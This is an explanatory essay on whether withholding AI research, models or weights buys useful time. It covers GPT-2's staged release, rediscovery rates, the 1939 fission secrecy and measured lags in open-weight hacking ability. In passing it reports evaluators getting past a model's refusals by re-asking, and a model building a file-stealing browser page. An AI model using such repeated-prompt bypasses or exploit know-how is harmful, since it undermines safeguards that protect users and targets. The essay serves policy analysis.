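# Withholding AI Research to Buy Time

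## Withholding research for a while and withholding it for good

Publication restraint in AI means withholding a piece of work, releasing it late, or releasing only part of it. The work may be a paper, a method, code, a trained model or access to one. AI researchers have traditionally shared nearly all of these, but since 2019 a few developers have held back particular models because they feared what others would do with them.

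The usual objection to withholding research is that others will soon have the same result anyway. Some defenders of restraint accept this. They think a delay of some months is worth having even if rivals are sure to get the result afterwards, because people can use those months to build defences, do safety research or pass a law. A rival here can be a competing laboratory, a state, a criminal group or anyone else who would obtain the withheld result later. What delays a criminal group may not delay a state at all, so it matters which rival a speaker has in mind.

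### What a developer can hold back

A developer can release or withhold each part of an AI project separately: the idea, the paper that reports the idea and results, the code and training data, the weights, and access to the model. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the working model. Access means being able to send queries to a model that stays on the developer's own machines. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a similar range, from basic insights to easy-to-use tools, and point out that each item helps different people. A paper without code is hard for unskilled attackers and defenders to use, although it often prompts somebody else to write the missing code.

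The parts also differ in how long anyone can withhold them. Another group may soon have the same idea. Weights can stay on a guarded server for years, but nobody can recall them once outsiders have copied them. Access is the only part that a developer can grant and later withdraw.

Permanent denial is withholding research to keep others from ever having it, while delay is withholding research in the expectation that the withholder will later publish it or someone else will reach the same result. The two can look identical from outside, since in both cases a company doesn't release the work. But because they rest on very different expectations, an objection that defeats one may not apply to the other.

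### GPT-2

The modern argument began with GPT-2, a small model by present standards, which OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word of a text, so it could continue any passage a user typed in. It had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and had learned from 8 million web pages. On familiar subjects it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses OpenAI feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text from it, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

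OpenAI said from the first day that some researchers could reproduce the model and release it. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first, and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey of the field, describes the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust.

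A day after the decision, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics working on language had reacted largely with hostility. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was courting the press.

OpenAI then let the model out in stages. It had released the 124-million-parameter version in February. In May it added one of 355 million, together with a collection of sample outputs from all four sizes, and gave selected partners the two largest models. A version of 774 million followed in August. The full model came out on 5 November, which The Next Web (2019) greeted with the headline *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*

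*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of what those nine months were for. Four outside groups studied GPT-2 under agreement. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to go ahead with the final release. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and showed that it could then produce propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time, but it had estimated in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% or better. OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing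 it, few of whom seemed able to carry it out. It admitted that it could not see what states or skilled criminal groups were doing.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he would publish a replica but changed his mind after talking with researchers.

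Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, built a replica of GPT-2 and put its weights online in late August for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they did it. They took the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and changed it to match GPT-2's training objective. OpenAI had described its data as pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of, so the students collected such pages themselves. They guessed at the details of the filtering after trying several times, without success, to ask OpenAI. The computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google provided it. Neither student had worked on language models before, but their model predicted unseen text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests.

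### The objection from replication

Brook (2025) writes in *AI's Robin Hood* that the students did this to prove a point. Their point, according to Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed Gokaslan, was that partial publication is futile because a malicious actor would find replication straightforward. Gokaslan also compared OpenAI's delay with the practice in software security, where a researcher who finds a flaw often gives the manufacturer about a month before telling the public, and by that standard the delay looked long.

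The students had another reason for publishing, which people often confuse with the futility claim. They believed that large language models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text, so withholding the models deprived defenders of that tool. Unlike the futility claim, which is that withholding doesn't work, this argument, if right, means that withholding does harm even when it works.

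OpenAI partly accepted the futility claim. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that once the smaller model and its description were public, obscurity could no longer serve as a release strategy, because motivated actors could replicate the rest. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use for the same reason but might be valuable as a precedent. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes her in its account of a similar case in 2026, when Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected defenders.

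The replication showed that two capable students, starting from published code and using someone else's computers, could match the model six months after its announcement. It did not show that a spammer could have done so in February. Solaiman and colleagues expected the staged release to matter mainly for people of low and middling skill. Shevlane and Dafoe give the general reason, which is that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use a result but not to find it themselves. A state with its own laboratories is above that range of skill.

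A delay for everybody, however, lasts only until one capable group publishes or the work leaks. Once the Brown students had posted their weights, the spammer had no need to replicate anything. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper on release methods, reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that the weights leaked after 12 days.

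The absence of misuse also does not settle who was right about GPT-2. The forums OpenAI observed could have been quiet because nine months of caution helped or because the model was never very dangerous.

### Toner's reply

The clearest answer to the futility objection came six years later from Helen Toner, who agrees with much of it. Toner works on strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and once sat on OpenAI's board. Her April 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues against a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from terrorists and other malicious actors indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner does accept that such models may be coming and that a single attack could be catastrophic.

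The cost of training the best model in the world keeps rising, but the cost of reaching any given level of performance falls fast once someone has reached it. Toner therefore separates policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models are at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. Misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because the novice only needs a model that is good enough. Toner estimates that a task that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years.

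A government might instead try to deny that capability permanently. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, and the level of enrichment required, had kept falling since 1945. Inspectors would have started with a few large plants and eventually had to inspect farms, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year they would have intruded on more people while stopping fewer of them from building a bomb. Real nuclear controls never had to go that far. The Knight First Amendment Institute likewise attributes what success they had to the physical bottleneck of enriched uranium, and stresses how much even that success cost.

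Opponents of restraint usually stop there, which Toner thinks is too early because the dangerous capability is still coming. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, during which society knows roughly what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare. Her examples, many of which don't involve AI, include helping operators of water and power systems rework their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers them as sketches, since she isn't an expert in infrastructure security or biosecurity.

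Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide availability, and Toner approves of the current practice of keeping the newest models private while open equivalents follow months or years later. Researchers can also lengthen it by foreseeing a capability earlier, for instance by testing how much current models help people with laboratory work, so that preparation starts sooner. Only delaying availability involves withholding anything. Part of what people credit to restraint may be due to good forecasting.

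Toner limits her argument to misuse and explicitly excludes loss of control, the danger that AI systems themselves escape human direction. Societies have long experience of coping with new tools in bad hands but none of coping with machines more capable than people, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work there. Nor does the argument apply to policies aimed at the frontier, such as those meant to slow a rival state. Controls on chip exports, she says, cannot stop someone with eight processors in a basement but might well reduce the number of players who can build the largest clusters.

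The buffer may also be too short, even for misuse. A new technique might suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking, or the necessary repairs might be too hard to carry out. In a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, Helen Toner compares a teenager who can use a new model almost at once with the thousands of infrastructure operators who must update very old code. She expects a dangerous transition even if defenders win in the end.

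She adds that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many turn out to want roughly what she wants, which is a delay of a year or two before open release and time for defenders to prepare. If so, much of the disagreement is about the word "nonproliferation".

### Four premises

Toner's essay defends a general strategy. A developer with a particular model or paper in hand needs something more specific, and the case for withholding it temporarily comes down to four claims:

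1. Withholding delays rivals, who get the thing later than they would have if the developer had published it.
2. Some action that people could take during the delay would reduce the harm.
3. People do in fact take that action, and in time.
4. The gain from all this exceeds the cost of withholding.

Bought time, the measure of premise 1, is how much later a rival obtains a result when the research is withheld than when it is published. Someone who needed a ready-made copy of the full GPT-2 could get one in late August 2019 instead of mid-February, a delay of about six months. For Nvidia, which could train a larger model itself, the delay must have been shorter and may have been close to zero.

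"They will get it anyway" is a claim about only one of those two dates. It means that the rival will eventually arrive even if the developer withholds. If true, it rules out permanent denial, which requires that the rival never arrive. It does not rule out Premise 1, which requires only that the rival arrive later than it otherwise would.

The other three premises also survive. Whether a software flaw can be repaired, and whether anyone will install the repair, does not depend on whether attackers will eventually learn of the flaw. If anything, people have more reason to prepare for something that is certain to arrive, since a defence against something that never comes is wasted. The drawbacks in premise 4 depend on who goes without the model or the paper in the meantime, and for how long. Eventual arrival limits how much a delay can achieve, but it doesn't show that the drawbacks outweigh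 the benefits.

None of this makes the four premises true, and the case for withholding depends on all of them. GPT-2 is a mixed case. Withholding it delayed some rivals, and researchers used the time, but the detector they built fell short of what OpenAI thought a working system would need. If premise 1 holds and premises 2 and 3 fail, withholding only delays the harm. A later harm is usually better than an earlier one, but that is a much weaker reason for keeping a result from everyone who would have used it well.

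To defeat the argument for a temporary delay, a critic therefore has to claim more than that rivals will eventually catch up. The critic could argue that rivals will catch up just as soon without publication, that no useful defence exists, that nobody will build one, or that waiting does more harm than good. Each claim needs its own evidence. The Brown students' $50,000 replica is evidence for the first, since it suggests that the delay was short in GPT-2's case.

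## How much time withholding adds

We know when the Brown students caught up with OpenAI, but not how much OpenAI's restraint delayed them. The observed lag is the time between the first holder getting a capability and a rival getting it. Bought time is the part of that lag caused by withholding. To measure it, we would need to know when the rival would get the capability with withholding and when it would get it with publication. Only one of these ever happens, so we have to estimate the date of the other.

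Withholding a method buys less time than the observed lag because a rival also needs time to apply published work. It has to understand the paper, write the code, collect the data and train the model. Suppose a laboratory withholds a method and a rival has it working twelve months later. If the rival would have needed one month to apply the published paper, withholding bought eleven months. But if the rival could not have afforded the necessary computers until month nine, it would have succeeded in month ten even with the paper, so withholding bought only two months. If it could not have afforded them until month eleven, withholding bought nothing, despite the twelve-month lag.

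The one month for applying a result is an assumption, but computer security offers some evidence about how long this step can take. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, examined a private group's collection of software flaws and exploits, the programs that use those flaws to attack. After finding a flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit, though one took 955 days. Rebuilding a large AI model from a paper could easily take longer than a month.

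### What ends a lead

People who say that others will get there anyway usually mean independent rediscovery, in which a rival reaches the same result without access to the withheld work. A lead can also end when another group finds and publishes the result, which helps even rivals who would never have found it. Theft helps the thief, and it also helps everyone else if the thief posts the files. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) mentions the Shadow Brokers, who released secret hacking tools of the US National Security Agency. One of the software flaws revealed this way made the WannaCry worm possible.

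Employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them, including what they know about what failed. Even if a company sells access to a model but keeps the weights, a rival can send the model many questions and train its own model on the answers, which copies some of the ability without revealing the method behind it.

Merely knowing that a result is possible helps a rival justify spending money on work that might otherwise have looked like a dead end. A laboratory that announces a result but withholds the details therefore gains less time than one that stays silent. But if a laboratory stays silent, nobody outside it can prepare for the result.

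A rival can pursue all these routes at once, and the lead ends when the first one succeeds. Suppose a rival would take 12 months on average to rediscover a result, and 24 months on average to steal it or hire someone who knows it. The lead would then last 8 months on average, assuming constant and independent rates. Withholding a paper doesn't prevent theft or hiring, so a developer that wants the full 12 months also has to secure its computers and keep its staff.

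### One rival and four

How much time withholding adds depends heavily on the number of rivals, as a simple model shows. Suppose each rival has the same chance of finding the result every month and takes twelve months on average. A rival that has searched for six months without success then still has an average of twelve months to go. Suppose also that anyone can apply the published result in one month.

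A single rival then takes 12 months on average to make the discovery if the laboratory withholds it. If the laboratory publishes, the rival has it at the end of the first month, or slightly earlier in the 8% of cases where it makes the discovery itself during that month. The average with publication is 0.96 months, so withholding adds about 11 months.

With four rivals, the first finds the result after 3 months on average. If that rival publishes it or causes the feared harm, the lead ends. Publication would have cut the average to 0.85 months. This is less than a full month because there is a 28% chance that one of the four would have found the result within the month anyway. Withholding therefore adds about 2.1 months.

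Let *m* be one rival's average wait, *n* the number of rivals and *a* the time needed to apply the published result. Withholding adds (*m*/*n*) × e^(−*na*/*m*) on average. The exponential term is the chance that no rival has found the result by the time a published version would have been working. If a rival has found it by then, publication would have made no difference. If none has, the average remaining wait until one does is *m*/*n*.

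The constant rate is the least realistic assumption. As computing gets cheaper, more groups can afford to try, and each can run more experiments. If the rate starts at the same level but doubles every year, the average wait for a single rival falls from 12 months to 8, and the time bought falls to 7 months. With four rivals the change is small, because the lead usually ends before costs have fallen far.

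| Average, in months | One rival | Four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| First arrival with withholding | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| First arrival with publication | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Bought time, constant rate | 11.0 | 2.1 |
| Bought time, rate doubling every year | 7.0 | 1.8 |

These are averages, and any particular lead may be much shorter. Even at the constant rate, a single rival has a 39% chance of arriving within six months, and with four rivals the chance that at least one does is 86%.

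The figure of 2.1 months assumes that the lead ends when the first rival finds the result, which may not be the case. Suppose the four rivals are criminal groups that do not share what they find. On average, the first still has the result after 3 months, but the last does not have it until month 25, whereas publication would have given it to all four in about a month. If the harm grows with the number of groups that have the result, withholding is worth more than 2.1 months suggests. The model also treats the four searches as independent, which they rarely are. Laboratories that follow the same idea tend to succeed or fail together, so the first one finds the result later than month 3, even if each laboratory's average speed is the same.

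### Who gains from publication

In the model, every rival has the same skill, but Shevlane and Dafoe list ways that real attackers differ. Some would acquire the knowledge even without the publication, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. They might discover it themselves, get it from another attacker or read it in someone else's paper. If attackers share what they find, only one group among them needs to be capable of finding it.

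Attackers also differ in how well they can understand and use research. Some never read it, or would not understand it. Others would understand it but lack the money and additional know-how to use it. Sometimes an attacker can even use work intended for defence, for example by studying the design of a detector to evade it.

Withholding research buys less time against attackers who would soon have the knowledge anyway (counterfactual possession) or who lack the capacity to use it quickly once it is published. It therefore most delays people between these extremes, in a band of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. The limits of this band depend on the kind of knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have had an idea, even strong laboratories need the paper, so the band extends upwards to include them. If anyone can run a piece of attack code, the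 band extends downwards to people with almost no skill.

A single AI project can contain several kinds of knowledge, each useful to different groups. The central idea helps strong groups that lacked only the idea. The code matters more to weaker groups, since strong ones can write their own from the paper. The weights matter most to groups that cannot pay for training, so a developer that publishes the paper but keeps the weights mainly delays groups that are short of money.

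People who favour publication often argue that the most capable adversary, usually a state, could do the work itself. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the whole population of wrongdoers matters, and most of them have far less talent and computing power than a state. They add that many groups able to rebuild a model from a paper could not have come up with the paper's idea themselves.

### What others will publish anyway

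Shevlane and Dafoe take into account what attackers would discover for themselves, but they think a researcher deciding whether to publish should ignore the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same result. The researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

The figures above show why publishing is attractive. Suppose a laboratory has a dangerous result that a criminal group would take twelve months on average to find. Four other laboratories would each find it at the same rate and publish it. The first laboratory would then delay the criminals by only a little over two months by withholding, which may not seem worth the trouble. If all five laboratories reason like this, all five publish, and each is right that the others would. If all five withheld, they would delay the criminals by eleven months, about nine months more than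 the first laboratory could by withholding alone.

However, a laboratory that withholds alone adds only two months. If it assumes it will add eleven because a general rule would, it overestimates its effect and may give up a good deal for a rule that nobody else follows. The exclusion is therefore the wrong way to estimate what one decision will do. The field-wide question is a good one for people who can set a rule for the field, such as journal editors, funders, regulators or a group of laboratories negotiating a common policy.

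Restraint by one laboratory can make restraint by others more likely. Chip Huyen saw this kind of value in the staged release of GPT-2. An estimate of the time bought should include this effect to the extent that evidence supports it. A laboratory can also offer to withhold only if the others do, so that it loses less if they refuse.

### How often people rediscover software flaws

Software flaws are the best source of measured rates of rediscovery. Governments keep some flaws secret so they can use them to spy on people, and they need to know how soon someone else will find the same flaws. Two studies from 2017 give different estimates.

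Ablon and Bogart studied a collection of just over 200 exploits covering the years 2002 to 2016. Outsiders discovered and disclosed 5.76% of the underlying flaws in a typical year, 0.87% over 90 days, and 40% over the whole fourteen years. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before its flaw became public, although a quarter lasted no more than a year and a half.

Herr and colleagues used 2,679 records of mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the phone system Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Android's rate reached 20.2% within three months, compared with the less than 1% that RAND had found over the same length of time. These figures correct an earlier version, in which the Chrome and Firefox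 rates were about three percentage points higher, partly because the Chrome count included repeated reports by the same person and duplicates generated by Google's own testing software.

Herr and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differences in the studies' data and questions. RAND studied flaws that one group had selected for use in attacks, and measured how often the public found them too. The other study counted any two parties, whatever their skill, who reported the same flaw to the software's maker. All of its software was open source, while about 60% of the flaws RAND studied were in closed systems. Search methods may also matter, since Ablon and Bogart note that automated testing often finds different flaws than people find by hand.

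Even the higher rates may be too low. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw, people have little reason to report it again, and criminals who find it may never report it. Records are also incomplete. In 2014, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other after it had gone unnoticed for years, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

Some of the disagreement may also come from the choice of statistic. RAND's 5.76% is a median over one-year periods, so a few years with many rediscoveries have little effect on it. Ablon and Bogart found that a constant rate of discovery fitted the lifetimes of 127 of their exploits reasonably well. At a constant rate, an average lifetime of 6.9 years implies that outsiders find about 13.5% of the flaws in the first year, close to the 12.7% in the other study. Given the margin of error on the 6.9 years, the share could be from about 11%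 to 17%.

These rates are much lower than the one in the worked example, where a single rival has a 63% chance of success in the first year. They are probably too low for AI research. Large programs contain many flaws, and two people searching the same program often find different ones, whereas AI laboratories often work on the same few problems.

A low rate of rediscovery also doesn't show that a secret delays anyone. Ablon and Bogart think a serious attacker can get an affordable unpatched flaw for almost any target. One particular flaw might therefore stay secret for seven years without delaying a single break-in, because attackers use another. Similarly, a rival who never rediscovers a withheld AI method may still reach the same fixed capability by a different one.

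For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. This is partly because the period of observation was short. But the same pattern would appear if some flaws were easier to find than others, because people would find the easy ones quickly and mostly hard ones would remain. By the same reasoning, a developer whose result nobody has matched after six months can expect a longer remaining lead than it could at first, unless computing has become so much cheaper that many more groups are looking.

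### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

Physicists once tried to adopt a rule for withholding research across a whole field. Spencer Weart recounts this in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), using letters and interviews. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had been thinking since 1933 about a nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom struck by a neutron releases more neutrons, which then strike other atoms. He feared that it would lead to a bomb. In January 1939, in New York, he heard that neutrons could split uranium, a process called fission. He suggested to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that they keep further work on fission secret, but Fermi answered "Nuts!"

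By the middle of March, groups at Columbia and in Paris had both found that fission releases neutrons. The Paris group, under Frédéric Joliot, published its finding. At Columbia, Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, outnumbered Fermi, so he reluctantly asked the *Physical Review* to hold back the group's papers. At the end of the month Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to keep credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts, and a group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers.

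Joliot refused. He had little sympathy with secrecy, and his team did not believe that everyone would keep to an agreement that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees. If others published first, the French might not get the money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already seen the crucial neutrons, so the secret seemed to be out. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, gives a slightly different reason, which is that the *Physical Review* had published a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined.

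The plan to withhold fission results bought no time. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but either figure makes a chain reaction plausible. Weart reports that the paper led physicists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to approach their governments, which then began to support research. The physicists had not learned how to build a bomb, but learning that a chain reaction was probably possible was enough to get the work started.

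Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, asked him to. Later that year German scientists measured carbon's absorption themselves, got the wrong answer and gave up on carbon. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. The French physicists also preferred deuterium, and when they fled to England the British followed their lead.

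Weart thinks that publishing the carbon result could have put all these groups on a different track, and might conceivably have changed the course of the war. If he is right, withholding one number delayed the German reactor programme for years. A constant rate of rediscovery would not have predicted such a long delay, which happened because German scientists looked for the answer, made a mistake and stopped looking. A correct German measurement would have cut the delay to months. Weart's claim also depends on what German scientists would have done with the right number, since they would still have had to build a reactor.

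In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which could itself undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. Three weeks later the *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of this process but had not connected it with fission. Any German physicist who read the letter then needed only to draw Turner's inference from the result.

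Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a committee to read American papers on fission before publication. Weart dates his proposal to around the beginning of June, and the Smyth Report dates it to April. Breit offered authors eventual publication under the original date, and within a few weeks his committee controlled what was published on fission in the United States, without any government order. The war had changed the situation since April 1939. French physicists had withheld their own fission work since the war began, and now that German troops were overrunning France, few Americans still needed persuading. The editors agreed to cooperate, as the *Physical Review* had in 1939, and nearly every important American physics paper passed through a single editor. AI researchers can post a paper or a set of weights online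 without asking an editor, so a similar rule for AI would need some other way to stop any group that disagrees.

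## How fast rivals have caught up in AI

Several groups have measured how far the leading AI models are ahead of their rivals, mostly by comparing closed models with open-weight ones. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so once one reaches a given level of capability, a criminal or a small company with no training budget can use that capability too. These studies all measure the observed lag, and none isolates the time bought by withholding research.

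### Open-weight models on general tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. It used its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and measured its lag as the time since the last day on which the best closed model had not been significantly better.

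The estimated lag depends on how Epoch defined "significantly". Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model that is probably worse can count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

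Even six months can understate the lag that matters for withholding. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, slightly above the 150.0 that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in August 2025 and below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored in November. By score alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release, because closed models first passed its level in November. But someone worried about a fixed capability that GPT-5 was the first to have would count from August, which makes the lag more than eight months.

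Epoch thinks its average may understate the true gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. The leading companies also do not always release their best models, so the comparison omits some of the best closed models.

The lag also varies with the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. On that index, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. On a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the lag was about seven months. A developer deciding whether to withhold one ability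 would therefore learn little from the average lag across all abilities.

Each of these figures also measures how long a lead lasted before rivals closed it. Leads that are still open may turn out to be longer or shorter.

### Hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured the lag only for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, with earlier closed models. AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months before it. In unpublished tests of open-weight models from January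 to September 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. AISI's overall figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has only a few such networks, and because a model can stall either by not knowing how to break through the next step or by losing track of a long plan.

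An open-weight model may well be more useful to a criminal than a closed model with the same score. A long run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with either of the closed models that GLM-5.2 resembled, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. Nobody can monitor or ban a person running a downloaded copy.

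The closed models that AISI used for comparison all dated from February 2026 or earlier. In April, two newer ones, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its July figures could not be used to predict how soon open-weight models would match them. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They measured how far it and other models got towards a working attack using 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

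A newer estimate covers GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in the summer of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on an Epoch index of hacking ability, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch and AISI used different tests, so the newer estimate doesn't mean the gap has widened since July.

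Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview. If so, it took roughly five months, counting from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights, as dated in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Counting Barry's six to seven months back from the same release gives a starting point of about February, before the announcement. Barry's figure deserves more weight because it is a measurement, while Lambert's view is a judgement. But an attacker may not need a model as good as Mythos Preview. Lambert also describes how Epoch used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it, though an attacker would still have had to get people to open the page.

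### Rival companies and rival countries

Well-funded competitors catch up much sooner than open-weight developers. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks, from start to finish. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In July, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was still stalling about a third of the way through the same attack.

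OpenAI could not have built GPT-5.5 in the 16 days after the announcement. It must have started work on the model long before then, so Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public can hardly have delayed it. But withholding the weights of Mythos Preview may have delayed, by several months, a criminal group that could not train such a model itself. The group could try to misuse GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's service, under OpenAI's safeguards, or wait for an open-weight model of the same ability.

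Release dates can also differ from the dates when the two companies first had their models working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". His post appears in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary otherwise sceptical of Anthropic's account of its own restraint. If he is right, Anthropic had the model about two months before the public heard of it, and any lag measured from April is about two months too short. Outsiders do not know when OpenAI first had GPT-5.5 working, so the gap between the two companies could have been much longer than 16 days, or there could have been none.

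A month later, Amodei estimated the usual gaps in an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). To explain why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run was a large concession, he wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. These figures are rough upper limits and don't show the average gap. Amodei sees more of the industry than an outside researcher does, but the passage doesn't explain how he reached these figures, and smaller gaps make his six-week delay look more generous.

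Covino and Delaney, in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, cite expert estimates that Chinese AI is 7 to 10 months behind American AI. They regard the unreleased models inside American companies as the real frontier, which a comparison of released models leaves out. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, so it isn't clear whether leaving out unreleased models makes the estimated gap too large or too small.

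Being a month behind also means missing more progress than it used to. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, it estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a rival six months behind is missing as much progress as one twelve months behind would have missed the year before.

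### Why old capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead

Toner's case for an adaptation buffer assumes that a given level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper to reach. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why this happens and why the leader can still stay ahead.

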